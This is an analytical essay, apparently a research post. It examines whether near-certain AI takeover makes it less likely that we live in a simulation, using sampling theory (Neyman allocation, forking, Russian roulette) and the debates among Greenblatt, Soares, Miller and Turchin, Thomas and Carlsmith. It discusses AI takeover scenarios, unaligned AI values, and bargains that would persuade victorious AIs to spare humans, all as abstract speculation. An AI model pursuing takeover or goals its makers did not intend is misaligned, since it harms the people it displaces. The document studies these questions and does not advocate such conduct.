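Importance sampling, which Herman Kahn developed at the RAND Corporation between 1949 and 1951 for calculations about nuclear shielding, uses the same device. Very few neutrons get through a good shield, so plain simulation would have needed billions of particles. Haugh (2017), in *Further Variance Reduction Methods*, considers a more extreme case, in which a normally distributed quantity lands at least 25 standard deviations above its average. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10^137 draws to see this happen once. Ten million draws from a distribution centred on the rare region, after reweighting, are enough to estimate its probability to within about half a per cent.

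Shlegeris and Greenblatt use "importance sampling" loosely, and Greenblatt notes that some of the tricks he has in mind are not quite analogous to it. *Monte Carlo Integration* uses the term more strictly. Importance sampling places samples where the quantity of interest is large, and *adaptive* sampling places them where it varies most. Shlegeris's simulator does something closer to adaptive sampling.

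The distinction could matter a great deal for doomed planets, because they have the highest takeover rate. Suppose the simulator picks each planet at random and can only adjust the odds of picking each kind. Its best policy is then to make those odds proportional to frequency times √p, which gives doomed planets about 585 of the 1,000 runs and open planets 415. This method has nearly twice the variance of fixed quotas, because random picking adds an error that quotas avoid. A competent simulator that could sort planets in advance would therefore use quotas. But the takeover inference requires that the simulator use quotas, not just some kind of importance sampling.

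### Stopping and forking

The simulator can make some of its decisions after a run starts. The early shutdowns and extra runs that Shlegeris suggests correspond to techniques that physicists and graphics programmers call Russian roulette and splitting.

In Russian roulette, the program randomly ends some unpromising runs. It continues each one with probability q and multiplies the result by 1/q; otherwise it records a zero. A run that would produce F therefore contributes q × F/q = F on average, the same as if the program had finished every run. If q is one in ten, about nine in ten unpromising runs end early, and each of the rest counts ten times. The estimate becomes noisier, but the computing time saved can more than make up for it.

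Splitting instead makes k copies of a promising run, lets each continue independently and gives each a weight of 1/k. *Monte Carlo Integration* uses the example of neutrons that have got most of the way through a reactor shield, which are worth copying because few others will reach the far side. The choice to stop or copy can depend on anything that has happened in the run so far, and if the program makes that choice at every step, the result is a branching tree of histories.

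Path tracing, which Greenblatt mentions, uses both techniques to render a picture by simulating the paths that light takes between its sources and the viewer. As *recent advancements* (2024) explains, the program ends paths that are unlikely to contribute much to the image and branches them in important regions, using weights to prevent bias. *EARS* (Rath, Grittmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for choosing how much to stop and branch, which provably converges to the most efficient amounts if its estimates of variance and the computation required are perfect. The textbook chapter *Russian Roulette and Splitting* defines this efficiency as one divided by the product of variance and running time.

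That definition lets us work out when a simulator should fork a civilisation. Suppose that simulating a history until just before powerful AI takes ten units of computing, and simulating what happens next takes one. Suppose also that half of all histories reach that point with a takeover chance of 0.9 and half with 0.1. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from what happens afterwards and 0.16 from differences between the earlier histories. Running k copies from that point reduces the first part to 0.09/k but doesn't change the second, because all the copies share a past. The product of variance and computing per history is 2.75 with no forking, 2.46 with two copies and 2.47 with three, and it rises with more. Two or three copies are therefore best, but they save only about a tenth of the computing.

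If the histories instead arrive with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, nearly all the uncertainty is still unresolved. The best number of copies is then fifteen or sixteen, and forking makes the simulator about four times as efficient. So forking helps a lot only when the outcome is still open at the fork. Any view that weights observers by measure faces the problem of how to count the people in the copies, who share a past and differ only after the fork.

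When the result of a run is almost certain, the simulator can stop the run and record the probability, which is simpler than Russian roulette. For example, if it estimates a 99% chance of takeover, it records 0.99. This adds no noise, and the recorded value is accurate as long as the estimate is.

AlphaGo relies on a judgement of this sort. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can search every line of play to the end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a "value network" to predict the winner from a given position. It was nearly as accurate as playing many games out from that position with their strongest move-choosing network, and needed 15,000 times less computation. The version of AlphaGo that played best gave equal weight to the value network's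 prediction and the result of one quickly played-out game.

The comparison with AlphaGo is limited because AlphaGo's search is designed to find a strong move. It favours moves that look good or that it has rarely tried, and doesn't favour positions merely because their outcome is uncertain. A simulator who wants to know how often takeover happens has to average over what civilisations actually do, including their blunders.

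### What the simulator has to be like

A simulator that knew an AI takeover was inevitable would have no reason to run our history if it only wanted to know whether the takeover happens. Greenblatt disputes that this is all a simulator would want to know, since it could also want to learn what the victorious AI ends up valuing.

Even a simulator with no further interests may want to know exactly how small the chance of escape is. Haugh considers the objection that it is enough to know that a rare event is very unlikely, and replies that everyone expects a nuclear power plant to have a small chance of meltdown, but the consequences are so bad that the designer wants to know how small. Suppose a simulator wants to estimate each kind of planet's chance of *escape* to within a tenth of its value. That takes about 100 runs if the chance is 0.5, and about 9,900 if it is 0.01. The simulator would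 then run doomed planets 99 times as often as open ones, unless it found a more efficient way to sample the escapes. Neyman's rule gives doomed planets fewer runs because it minimizes the error in the overall rate, which hardly changes if their chance of escape is 0.1% rather than 1%.

The simulator must also be unable to get its answer with less computation by reasoning. *Monte Carlo Integration* recommends replacing random sampling with exact calculation wherever this doesn't take too much computation, and a superintelligence might be able to calculate a great deal. If it could calculate every planet's chance of takeover, it would have no reason to run any of them for this purpose, and people on open planets would be no more likely to be simulated than people on doomed ones. The inference therefore needs a simulator that can recognise a doomed planet without running it but can't settle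 the other cases by reasoning. That combination is possible, since some outcomes are easier to predict than others. However, AlphaGo's value network learned to judge positions quickly by training on 30 million of them, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself. A simulator might likewise need to run a large number of full histories before it could recognise a doomed planet without running it.

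*Variance reduction* points out that the rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing the standard deviations in advance. The usual remedy is to take a small pilot sample first, but a pilot sample of doomed planets adds simulated people. If the simulator runs 1,000 of these planets and every one ends in takeover, it can be fairly confident that the chance of escape is below 0.3%, because at that rate it would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape. It might then never run such a planet again. But there would already be 1,000 simulated planets of this kind and 100 real ones, so 91% of the people on them would be simulated. If there were a million real ones instead, almost none of the people would be simulated.

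Skipping a kind of planet on a hunch is risky. If the simulator assumed that takeover was certain on doomed planets when its chance was really 0.9, its estimate of the overall rate would be five percentage points too high, and no number of runs elsewhere would reveal the mistake. Running too few planets of one kind can also make the estimate less precise. The graphics textbook chapter *Improving Efficiency* gives an example in which a program estimates the area under a curve that is almost flat except for one narrow bump. Compared with spreading samples evenly, putting most of them near the bump cuts the variance by a factor of 6.7, while favouring the flat parts multiplies it by 5.4. A cautious simulator would therefore keep running a few planets of every kind. In the two-planet example, a few hundred would be enough for most people on doomed planets to be simulated.

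Finally, the simulator must share our estimate of p. In the formula, p is the chance of takeover given what the simulator knows when it allocates its runs, which can be higher or lower than our estimate. A simulator that has never observed Earth and relies on a general model of how intelligent species arise might put us in a broad class where takeover happens 60% of the time, even if it is obvious to us that takeover will happen here. Or each planet's starting conditions may determine whether takeover happens there, but the simulator still has to run the planet once to learn the outcome.

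The simulator may also know more than we do. Suppose 100 real planets look alike to their inhabitants, who correctly estimate that takeover happens on 99% of them. The simulator knows that takeover is certain on 98 of the planets and has an even chance on the other two. It uses all 1,000 of its runs to simulate planets like those two. There are now 1,100 planets whose inhabitants have the same evidence, and 1,000 of them are simulated. Most people who are 99% sure of takeover would then be simulated, which is the opposite of what the takeover inference concludes from the same evidence.

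### Finding ourselves at an even chance

In that last example, 1,002 of the 1,100 planets have an even chance of takeover. Anyone who treated themselves as a random inhabitant of the 1,100 planets would have to lower their credence in takeover from 99% to about 54%. Greenblatt rejects this kind of reasoning, the reverse inference that simulated people should expect their chance of takeover to be near even.

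A reader replying to *Our Reality* made a broader version of this claim. The reader wrote that the simulator might run everything from the Big Bang forward and collect statistics, or it might do fewer runs from states where a small disturbance would barely change the outcome and more from states where it would change the outcome a lot. In the second case, we should find that coincidences drive events, especially coincidences that had about a 50/50 chance of going the other way, and that they drive important events more than trivial ones. Someone in the same discussion recalled joking about living in an "importance-sampled simulation" when a bullet missed Donald Trump by half an inch.

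One respondent used poker to explain why a simulator would sample this way. Someone testing a poker program could have it play 100 million random hands. Or they could deal 100,000 starting situations, play each out 100 times, and keep the 10,000 whose results vary most. A weak hand that the program always folds needs no more testing. The tester then plays each of the remaining 10,000 another 1,000 times, looks for the next cards that make the most difference, and continues from there. The first two rounds take 20 million hands, and after the first round most of the effort goes to hands whose outcome is still uncertain.

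One reader thought that which AI emerges probably depends mostly on what sort of species and civilisation builds it, and only partly on events shortly beforehand, such as who is president and whether he survives an assassination attempt. If so, the simulator gains more from running many different species than from branching one species' history at its dramatic moments. This is the same reason that two or three copies were enough when histories reached the eve of AI with very different prospects.

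Neyman's rule on its own gives the reverse inference only modest support, so a person who learned only that they were simulated should lean slightly towards expecting an uncertain future. Suppose that the chance of takeover is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across kinds of planet. Half of the real planets then have a chance between 0.25 and 0.75. If the simulator follows the rule, about 61% of its runs fall in that range. Planets with a takeover chance above 0.99 make up 1% of the real ones but only about 0.17% of the runs, a share about six times smaller.

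Forking can produce a much stronger effect. If only one history in 100 reaches a moment of even odds, and the simulator makes 1,000 copies there while running the other 99 once each, then 91% of the continuations start from that moment. So the reverse inference depends mainly on heavy forking, which is worthwhile only when simulating the past takes a lot of computation and most of the remaining uncertainty lies ahead. The even odds must also concern whatever the simulator is measuring. A simulator interested in takeover has no reason to fork a history over a close election or a near miss with a bullet unless the result could change which side ends up in control.

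## Why a certain takeover does not make a history useless to simulate

Neyman's rule gave no simulation runs to planets where takeover was certain, because the simulator in that calculation only wanted to know whether AI takes over, and it already knew the answer for those planets. Greenblatt replies that the simulator may also want to learn the values of the AI that takes over.

Greenblatt says those values could depend on the conditions a history starts from and on how events unfold around alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intended. Either could matter even if takeover was certain. He presents this as a plausible possibility and gives no figures.

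### What a simulator learns from a doomed planet

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of planet, doomed and open. On doomed planets, takeover is certain, and the AI that wins has one of three sets of values, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On open planets, takeover has a probability of 0.5, and every AI that wins has the same values.

A simulator that wants the whole distribution of outcomes has to estimate how often each one occurs. An outcome with chance p has a variance of p(1 − p), as before. Because the chances add up to 1, summing over the outcomes gives

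total variance = Σp(1 − p) = 1 − Σp²

The total variance is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 for doomed planets and 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 for open planets. This is also the chance that two independent runs of the same kind of planet end differently, so by this standard doomed planets are less predictable.

Neyman's rule still applies, with the square root of the total variance as the standard deviation. This is 0.787 for doomed planets and 0.707 for open ones, so doomed planets get 527 of 1,000 runs and open planets get 473. If there are 100 real planets of each kind, the simulated share is 84% for doomed planets and 83% for open ones. A simulator that only asked about takeover would give doomed planets no runs, so everyone on them would live in base reality.

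Only a few simulators need to be interested in more than takeover. Suppose that 99 out of 100 simulators ask only about takeover, the remaining one wants the whole distribution, and each has 1,000 runs. Doomed planets then get 527 of the 100,000 runs, or about 0.5%. But there are only 100 real doomed planets, so 84% of doomed planets are still simulated.

The three sets of AI values could come from differences in starting conditions or from luck along the way. The total variance is the same either way, but the best way to run the simulations differs. If the starting conditions fix the AI's values, copying a history partway through teaches the simulator nothing new about them, so each run needs new starting conditions. If late events fix them, such as which of several AI projects finishes first, the simulator should fork the history shortly before those events, even if takeover has been certain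 for years by then.

An interest in values also affects when the simulator stops. A simulator that only studies whether takeover happens can shut down a run as soon as humans are bound to lose, but one that also wants to know what the AI will value has to continue until that is settled, so its run includes people living in the years after defeat becomes certain. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin similarly expect the simulation to end or reset after humans either lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that they never build one. They add that it might also end if humans guarantee that they can only build one particular type.

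We can only guess whether AI values would vary this much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI takeover, guesses that they would. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) quotes him as saying that the histories in which humanity loses end in different ways, with perhaps 1% of histories ending in paperclips, another 1% in giant gold obelisks, and so on. Replying to Soares and Greenblatt under the same post, James Faville says he thinks it unlikely that physical circumstances settle in advance which unaligned AI a civilisation builds. So someone can believe that takeover is close to certain and that its results could still vary widely, and Soares seems to believe roughly this.

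A simulator interested in acausal trade mainly needs to learn the AI's values, because it can't offer a good bargain without knowing what the other side wants. A doomed planet will certainly have a powerful AI to trade with. If only one kind of AI is possible on an open planet, the simulator already knows what that AI would want.

Soares at first objected that simulations could not reveal an AI's values precisely enough for trade, because a distant civilisation can easily generate plausible histories but will struggle to concentrate on the ones that actually happened. He withdrew this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, conceding that simulators could probably watch for evolved species in their own region and sample one that was about to launch an unaligned AI. Even if the simulators had a much vaguer picture of other civilisations, unaligned AIs that found the simulations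 convincing should still accept the trades offered, at least if they could not predict any difference in values between the AIs involved. A simulator that only wants to know how common different AI values are has an easier task because its runs do not have to match any real civilisation, but its estimates can be no better than its model of how civilisations arise.

### When alignment is certain to succeed

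Greenblatt says the same about planets where alignment was never going to be a problem. Suppose the three sets of AI values are replaced by three groups of people who might direct the AI, with the same chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each group wants something different. The total variance is again 0.62, and these safe planets get as many runs as the doomed ones did.

Both speakers believe that how well the future goes could still vary widely if humans kept control. Greenblatt thinks the largest source of variation in how well the future goes is how the people in control decide what to do with it. He puts misalignment second and who those people are third, though he has little confidence in the order of these two. Shlegeris also puts human decisions first. Greenblatt guesses that even if people stayed in charge, remained basically sane and lived in countries about as democratic as France,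 they would achieve only 10% or 20% of the possible value, where a paperclip maximizer counts as zero.

These rankings concern how good the future is by Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's standards. An alien simulator might not care whether a human future was wasteful or excellent. But if it wanted to trade, it would need to know what the humans or their AI wanted, which could differ greatly between those two futures.

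### Whether unaligned goals attract simulations

In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin go further than Greenblatt and claim that a species likely to build unaligned AI is simulated more often than a wise one. Possible superintelligences with goals their makers did not want far outnumber those that share their makers' goals. Miller and Turchin argue that a simulator therefore needs many runs of reckless species to get a large enough sample, but few runs of species wise enough to build only aligned AI. They offer this as an explanation of why we find ourselves in a species racing to build something dangerous.

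But how much the goals vary in practice depends on how likely each one is, not just on how many are possible. A reckless species might be able to build AI with any of a million goals but use training methods that produce the same one 99% of the time. Two runs of its history would end differently only about 2% of the time, which is a total variance of about 0.02. A wise species whose aligned AI might serve any of five equally likely visions of the future has a total variance of 0.8, so Neyman's rule would give it about six times as many runs as the reckless species.

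Extra variety also makes less and less difference. With ten equally likely goals, two runs end differently 90% of the time. Going from ten goals to a million brings this close to 100% but raises the number of runs by only about 5%. The claim is stronger if the simulator wants a catalogue of every kind of AI it might meet, including the rare ones. The simulator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a goal that arises once in 10,000 histories. If the unaligned goals include many rare ones and the aligned goals do not, reckless species would get most of the runs.

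A commenter under *Our Reality* objects that some of the expanding AIs a simulator might meet would be aligned with their makers, and that the simulator needs an accurate picture of those too. Aligned AIs also differ from one another, because their makers do. A simulator might need only a few runs of each wise species, but it would have to cover many species to learn their AIs' goals. Miller and Turchin could reply with one of their own premises, that evolved minds vary much less than artificial ones. Neither they nor the commenter has data on how much either group's goals would vary.

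Finally, the differences have to matter to the simulator. Under the formula, paperclips and gold obelisks are no more alike than paperclips and a thriving human civilisation. Yet Miller and Turchin concede that superintelligences might all behave in the same predictable way, and a simulator preparing for conflict would then gain little from knowing which useless object its rival was making. But even a very weak interest in AI values can lead to many simulated people on doomed planets. If, in the two-planet example, a difference between two sets of AI values counts for a hundredth as much as the difference between takeover and no takeover, the doomed planets' total variance falls from 0.62 to 0.0062, and they get 100 of the 1,000 runs. There are also 100 real doomed planets, so half the people on doomed planets are still simulated.

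Miller and Turchin's claim therefore depends on facts about AI goals that nobody knows, while Greenblatt's requires only that some simulators care a little about what happens after a takeover.

### Why even odds lose their special place

The reverse inference is that if we are simulated, our chance of takeover is probably near one half, because a simulator learns most from a history with that chance. That reason is correct for a simulator that only wants to know whether a takeover happens. For a simulator that also wants to know what else happens, the most informative chance of takeover depends on how many different outcomes are possible with a takeover and how many without one.

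Let t be the chance of takeover. Let takeover lead to one of a equally likely outcomes, and let human control lead to one of b. Then

total variance = 1 − t²/a − (1 − t)²/b

This is largest when t = a/(a + b), which makes all the outcomes equally likely. If a and b are both 1, takeover has an even chance, as the reverse inference assumes. If AI might pursue any of ten goals while human control always leads to the same future, the most informative planets are those where takeover has a 91% chance. The figure falls to 9% if human control could lead to ten different futures and AI would always pursue the same goal.

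With ten outcomes on each side, the curve again peaks at one half but is almost flat. A planet where takeover is certain then gets only 2.7% fewer runs than an equally common planet with even odds, so learning that we are simulated would barely change our estimate of the chance of takeover.

The two-planet example gives a similar result. Half of the real people face certain takeover and half face even odds, so their average chance of takeover is 75%. Among simulated people, the average is 50% if simulators ask only about takeover, and 76% if they want the whole distribution.

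Heavy forking could still concentrate simulated people in unusual moments. But the simulator would fork at the points that determine what it wants to know. If it wants to know the AI's values, those points may come long after takeover has become unavoidable, or before anyone has thought about AI.

### Three meanings of "overdetermined"

Greenblatt calls takeover overdetermined if it happens regardless of the details. Other writers use the word more loosely, and it can cover three situations that give a simulator different reasons to run a history.

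In one, takeover has a physical chance close to 1. Soares has this in mind when he guesses that the result is "grossly overdetermined" from humanity's current position. He says that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival is not the same as believing that it survives in 20% of the Everett branches that start from here. Everett branches are the separate histories that exist side by side in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He would not be shocked if one result were more common than the other by a factor of about 2^75 (4 × 10^22).

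Matolcsi and Greenblatt both object that such an extreme ratio is hard to reconcile with believing that one's work on AI safety matters. Quantum chance affects which children are born, so if Soares's own existence changes the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, a little luck around the time he was conceived could change it by that much. Soares largely agrees when the period is decades, which is long enough to produce a different population, but he finds the extreme ratio much more likely over a period of years.

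An AI takeover can be certain by 2026 even though it was still uncertain in 1976, and the simulator chooses when to start. A simulator that only cares about takeover still has a reason to run the history from 1976, because the outcome is not yet settled. Some of those runs will reach a year after which takeover is certain, and the people in them then live in a doomed civilisation until the simulator ends the run.

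Takeover can also have several sufficient causes. Suppose three projects are each 90% likely to lose control of the AI they build, independently of one another, and one loss of control is enough for a takeover. The chance of takeover is then 99.9%, and stopping any one project only lowers it to 99%. Greenblatt's reply works best in this case, because the redundancy that makes takeover so likely also makes its results hard to predict. If the three AIs have different values and each project is equally likely to be the first to fail, about two in three pairs of runs end with different values in charge.

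Takeover can also be certain when it has only one cause. If every developer used the same training method and it always produced AI with the same hostile goal, both the takeover and the AI's values would be certain. A simulator that knew this would have little left to learn from simulating such a planet, and the takeover inference would be nearly right in that case.

The word can also describe a fact that is already settled but unknown to the person reasoning about it. Soares gives the example of someone who is 50/50 on whether humanity can solve alignment because they cannot tell whether the facts of computer science allow a civilisation to muddle through. Those facts do not vary between branches, and more thought or evidence would move the 50% towards 0% or 100%.

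A simulator that already understands the computer science has no reason to simulate us just because we don't. One that is as ignorant as we are may still need very few runs. If it gives takeover a 50% chance, but a single fact about computer science decides the fate of every civilisation, one run is enough to learn the answer for all of them. If each planet instead had an independent 50% chance of takeover, the simulator would again need 2,500 runs to estimate the takeover rate to within about one percentage point. The people on the planets could have the same evidence and the same 50% credence in both cases.

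### Soares and Greenblatt on refining the estimate

Soares and Greenblatt argued about such settled but unknown facts in the comments on Matolcsi's post, which proposes offering an unaligned AI a bargain involving simulations. Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure themselves by all adopting a policy before they know whether they will lose control of their AI. Under this policy, those that keep control would spend a small part of their resources, perhaps a thousandth, on persuading the victorious AIs elsewhere to spare the people they defeated.

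Soares replied that the scheme has a problem when the more competent civilisations can refine their estimate of the chance of takeover by thinking a little further. Once they see they are safe, they have no reason to join. He said that people don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat.

Greenblatt compared this to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for money. On heads, it gives you a larger sum, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, you can only lose by paying, but before the toss everyone would want to be someone who pays. Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy that looked best before you learned the result, so you pay. Greenblatt then replaced the coin with the question of whether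 the 20th digit of pi is odd. The digit is fixed and anyone could look it up, but he thinks this makes no difference. He imagined planets that all currently put their chance of takeover at 50%, though each could find out, with some thought, whether it was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Every one of them would prefer to agree on the insurance before thinking, just as a smoker would want to join the pool at the age of ten.

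Soares accepted that ignoring a late digit of pi might be fine. His test is whether the reward for ignoring a fact exceeds the value of knowing it, and knowing a digit of pi has little value. Ignoring facts about a civilisation's competence is different, because that competence is closely tied to how well the civilisation can reason about anything, including the deal. He compared the insurance to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print.

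Greenblatt answered that the pool could consist entirely of civilisations that look to us about as competent as ours. Even someone who puts the chance of takeover at 85%, as he understood Soares to do, should doubt that more than 99.9% of them would fail. Soares thought there was a decent chance that their failures were very strongly correlated, in which case hardly any would survive to pay.

Faville pointed out that an aligned AI would carry out the deal on behalf of present-day humans, and its ability to reason need not depend on its makers' competence. It could consider every physical fact about another civilisation's history and still leave out the logical facts needed to work out from that history whether alignment succeeds. To him, this seems much like leaving out a digit of pi. His argument answers Soares's point about fine print fairly well, but it does not address correlated failures.

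Whoever is right about the insurance, simulators have no reason to use an unrefined estimate when they choose what to run. Greenblatt's case for ignoring a fact depends on a deal that rewards people for ignoring it. Nobody rewards simulators for running uninformative histories, so their choices will reflect whatever they can work out.

Greenblatt imagines planets where everyone puts the chance of takeover at 50%. If a simulator only wants to know how often takeover happens and can tell which planets are nearly doomed and which are nearly safe, it has almost nothing to learn from simulating either kind. If it can't tell them apart, it must put the chance of takeover on each at 50%, and it has as much reason to simulate them as it could have for any planet. If it instead wants to know what the AIs will value, it may run many simulations of the nearly doomed planets even when it can tell which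 they are.

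## Whether facts about our own world can tell us about simulators

Simulators can study many civilisations before they decide which to run, but all our evidence about AI comes from one. The takeover inference uses that evidence to draw a conclusion about what simulators elsewhere choose to run. If we are in a simulation, though, our evidence describes a world that somebody made, and the simulator's own world may work differently.

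### Selective scepticism

Jonathan Birch raised a problem of this kind for the simulation argument and called it selective scepticism. Bostrom's argument relies on what we have learned about brains, physics and computers. If it persuades us that we are simulated, it also undermines its own evidence, because those findings come from a simulated world and we have little reason to think they hold in the world that contains the simulator's computer.

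The simulation argument can't simply trust all of our evidence either. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, points out that Bostrom's simulators save computing by faking things such as distant stars. But we also seem to have evidence that the stars are real, and by everyday standards that evidence is better than our evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do. Anyone who accepts both will conclude that they are not in a simulation of this sort. So the argument needs a reason to believe the computing estimates while doubting the stars.

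The takeover inference does better in one respect, because it concludes that we live in base reality. If that is right, our evidence about AI is evidence about the real world, so the conclusion does not undermine that evidence. But to decide whether the evidence favours base reality in the first place, we have to ask how likely we would be to have it if we were simulated, and that depends on simulators whose world we have never seen.

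Science and trade simulations partly avoid this problem. A simulator that wants to know which AIs real civilisations build has to get the development of AI roughly right, even if it fakes the stars. What simulated people learn about training AI systems should then hold for real civilisations too. But even an accurately simulated planet may be unrepresentative, because a simulator may run some kinds of planet more often than they occur. The simulator can correct for this with sampling weights, but the people inside do not know those weights.

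### An expected ratio in place of a high one

Thomas thinks this kind of objection is a serious problem for the usual argument that we are simulated, which needs evidence that simulated people far outnumber real ones. If we are simulated, we know very little about how many real people there are or how many simulations they run. He therefore uses the premise that, assuming we are *not* simulated, the expected ratio of simulated to real people (the average of the possible ratios, weighted by probability) is high. Under that assumption, our evidence is about base reality, so we can use it without contradiction. The expected ratio can be high even when the actual ratio is probably zero, because our descendants might run an enormous number of simulations if they ran any.

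Thomas counts only people in a suitable reference class, roughly those who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. He proves that

odds of being simulated ≥ expected ratio, assuming that one is not simulated

where the odds are the chance of being simulated divided by the chance of being real. The proof assumes that someone who knew only that they were in the class, and that its ratio was r, would give odds of r. To apply it to ourselves, we also need the class to be "admissible", which means that the rest of our evidence tells us nothing more about whether we are simulated or about the expected ratio.

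In his example, if we are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the class is simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one, so the expected ratio of simulated to real people is 10. We can give nine units of credence to "no simulations, and we are real" and one unit to "many simulations, and we are real". If there are many simulations, we are 100 times as likely to be in one as not, so "many simulations, and we are in one" gets 100 units. The total is 100 units for being simulated and ten for being real, so the odds that we are simulated are ten to one.

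Carlsmith argues that we need not accept the jump from a 10% chance of simulations to a 91% chance of living in one. The 100-to-1 ratio fixes how to divide our credence between being simulated and being real in a world with many simulations, but not how much credence the two get in total. Thomas applies the 90% and 10% only to the cases in which we are real. We could instead treat them as our overall credences and divide the 10% in the ratio of 100 to 1. The chance that we are simulated is then 9.9%. But if we are real, the chance that there are many simulations falls from 10% to about 0.1%.

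Both choices have uncomfortable consequences. Under the first, very weak evidence can make us nearly certain that we are simulated, much as it could under the self-indication assumption. Under the second, anyone who assumes they are in base reality has to be almost sure that nobody will run these simulations, even if every forecaster who looks at the technology puts the chance at 10%. Carlsmith concludes that we should be careful about keeping our ordinary beliefs unchanged when we assume that we are real.

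### What learning of a certain takeover would change

Suppose we found a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds. Bostrom and others have thought that this should make us confident that we are simulated ourselves. Thomas disagrees, because of how new evidence changes odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if we are simulated ÷ chance of the evidence if we are real)

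The fraction in brackets is called the Bayes factor. The discovery raises the odds only if simulated people are more likely to make it than real people are, and they may be less likely. Suppose real people run 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. Before the discovery, the odds that we are simulated are 10,100 to 1. After finding the laboratory, we know we must be in base reality or one of the first 100 simulations, so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

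Perhaps we learn only that simulations *appear* to exist, since we cannot see what happens inside the laboratory's computers. Thomas sees no reason why that appearance would be much more common among simulated people than among unsimulated people.

Thomas argues that finding simulations need not raise the odds that we are simulated. He does not discuss AI takeover, but by the same reasoning, learning that takeover is nearly certain need not lower those odds. In the example with 100 doomed and 100 open real planets and a simulator with 1,000 runs, the odds that we are simulated are 1,000 to 200 before we know which kind of planet we are on. That is 5 to 1, or a chance of 83%.

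We then learn that our planet is doomed, which is true for half of all real people. If the simulator only wants to know whether takeover happens, 16.6% of its runs are of doomed planets. The Bayes factor is then 0.166/0.5, or 0.33, and our chance of being simulated falls to the 62% found earlier. If the simulator also wants to know what the victorious AI values, the chance rises slightly, to 84%.

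Our evidence may also be misleading. Suppose that 90% of the people on doomed planets have strong evidence of a coming takeover, but so do 20% of those on open planets. If the simulator only asks about takeover, the evidence then lowers the odds less, because some of the open planets it simulates look doomed to the people on them.

| What the simulator asks, and how good our evidence is | Real people with the evidence | Simulated people with the evidence | Bayes factor | Chance that we are simulated |
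|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether takeover happens; reliable evidence | 50% | 16.6% | 0.33 | 62% |
| Also what the AI values; reliable evidence | 50% | 52.7% | 1.05 | 84% |
| Only whether takeover happens; misleading for some | 55% | 31.6% | 0.57 | 74% |

These calculations assume we know the simulator's interests. If we don't, we can follow Thomas and narrow the reference class to people who have strong evidence of a coming takeover. We then assume that we are real and ask how many people with such evidence anyone will simulate. The AI that takes over here might simulate its own past, including the warning signs, and unrelated simulators might also simulate people who see such signs.

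Suppose we are 90% sure that nobody will do either, but think there is a 10% chance that simulators will run 1,000 such civilisations for every real one. The expected ratio is 100, so by Thomas's reasoning we are at least 99% likely to be simulated. We would have to be 99.9% sure that nobody will simulate such people to bring the expected ratio down to 1. If we instead treat the 90% and 10% as overall credences, the chance that we are simulated is only about 10%. So the takeover inference can fail on Thomas's approach and succeed on the alternative, even with the same opinion of simulators.

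Thomas also considers the similar argument that simulators prefer interesting lives, so a dull life is evidence of being real. He follows Bostrom in calling such considerations weak and speculative, and adds that someone might simulate a whole world, including its dull lives, for the sake of the interesting ones. A doomed civilisation could likewise be part of a simulation that began when its fate was still undecided.

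The takeover inference might seem stronger if our evidence includes facts about the world as well as how things appear to us. Thomas's example is that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Few simulators would simulate so much empty space, so knowing this fact favours base reality. Including it in the reference class lowers the expected ratio, but leaving it out ignores relevant evidence. Thomas tentatively replies that appearances may support our being simulated so strongly that we no longer count as knowing the fact. An actual takeover would also favour base reality if simulators usually stop before it happens. But so far we only have forecasts of a takeover, which simulated people can have too.

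### Starting from our own world or from prior credence

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simulation argument. Type 1 arguments start from our standard story of the world. They use what we know about physics and computers to estimate what future civilisations could run, and conclude that most people like us are simulated unless something prevents it. Type 2 arguments rest only on the claim that we cannot give much credence to being real in a world where nearly everyone in our position is simulated, so they don't need these estimates. For example, if we give 20% credence to living in a world with 999,999 simulated people in our position for every real one, we can give at most one in five million to living in such a world and being real. Carlsmith prefers Type 2 because it is less exposed to the charge of selective scepticism.

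In the standard story, even if our descendants run many ancestor simulations, they will have lost some details of our time, so none of the simulated people will have exactly the books on our shelves. We can see our books, so it seems easy to conclude that we are not among those people.

We can see what is wrong with this by comparing the possible worlds before looking at any evidence. Suppose there is one real 21st century and nine simulated ones, and a particular bookshelf stands in one of the ten. We have no more reason to expect it in the real one than in any given simulation, so each of the ten possibilities deserves the same prior credence. Seeing the bookshelf rules none of them out, so our chance of being real is 10%. This reasoning applies to worlds that have the same structure and differ only in who occupies which place.

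Carlsmith extends this to a case in which most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history are simulated squid-people. We can see that we are not squid-people, but he still thinks we cannot give much credence to being real humans in such a world. A world in which a real non-human species simulates humans has much the same structure.

The takeover inference needs a Type 2 argument, with a prior credence about how simulators choose which civilisations to simulate. It sounds like a Type 1 argument when it starts from the fate of humans and supposes that simulators prefer lizard people. But being human is no better evidence of being real than owning certain books, because in a world with the same structure, the lizard people are doomed and simulators simulate humans. Looking doomed is better evidence if simulators choose civilisations by whether they look doomed, because the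 doomed-looking civilisation is then the real one, whichever species it belongs to.

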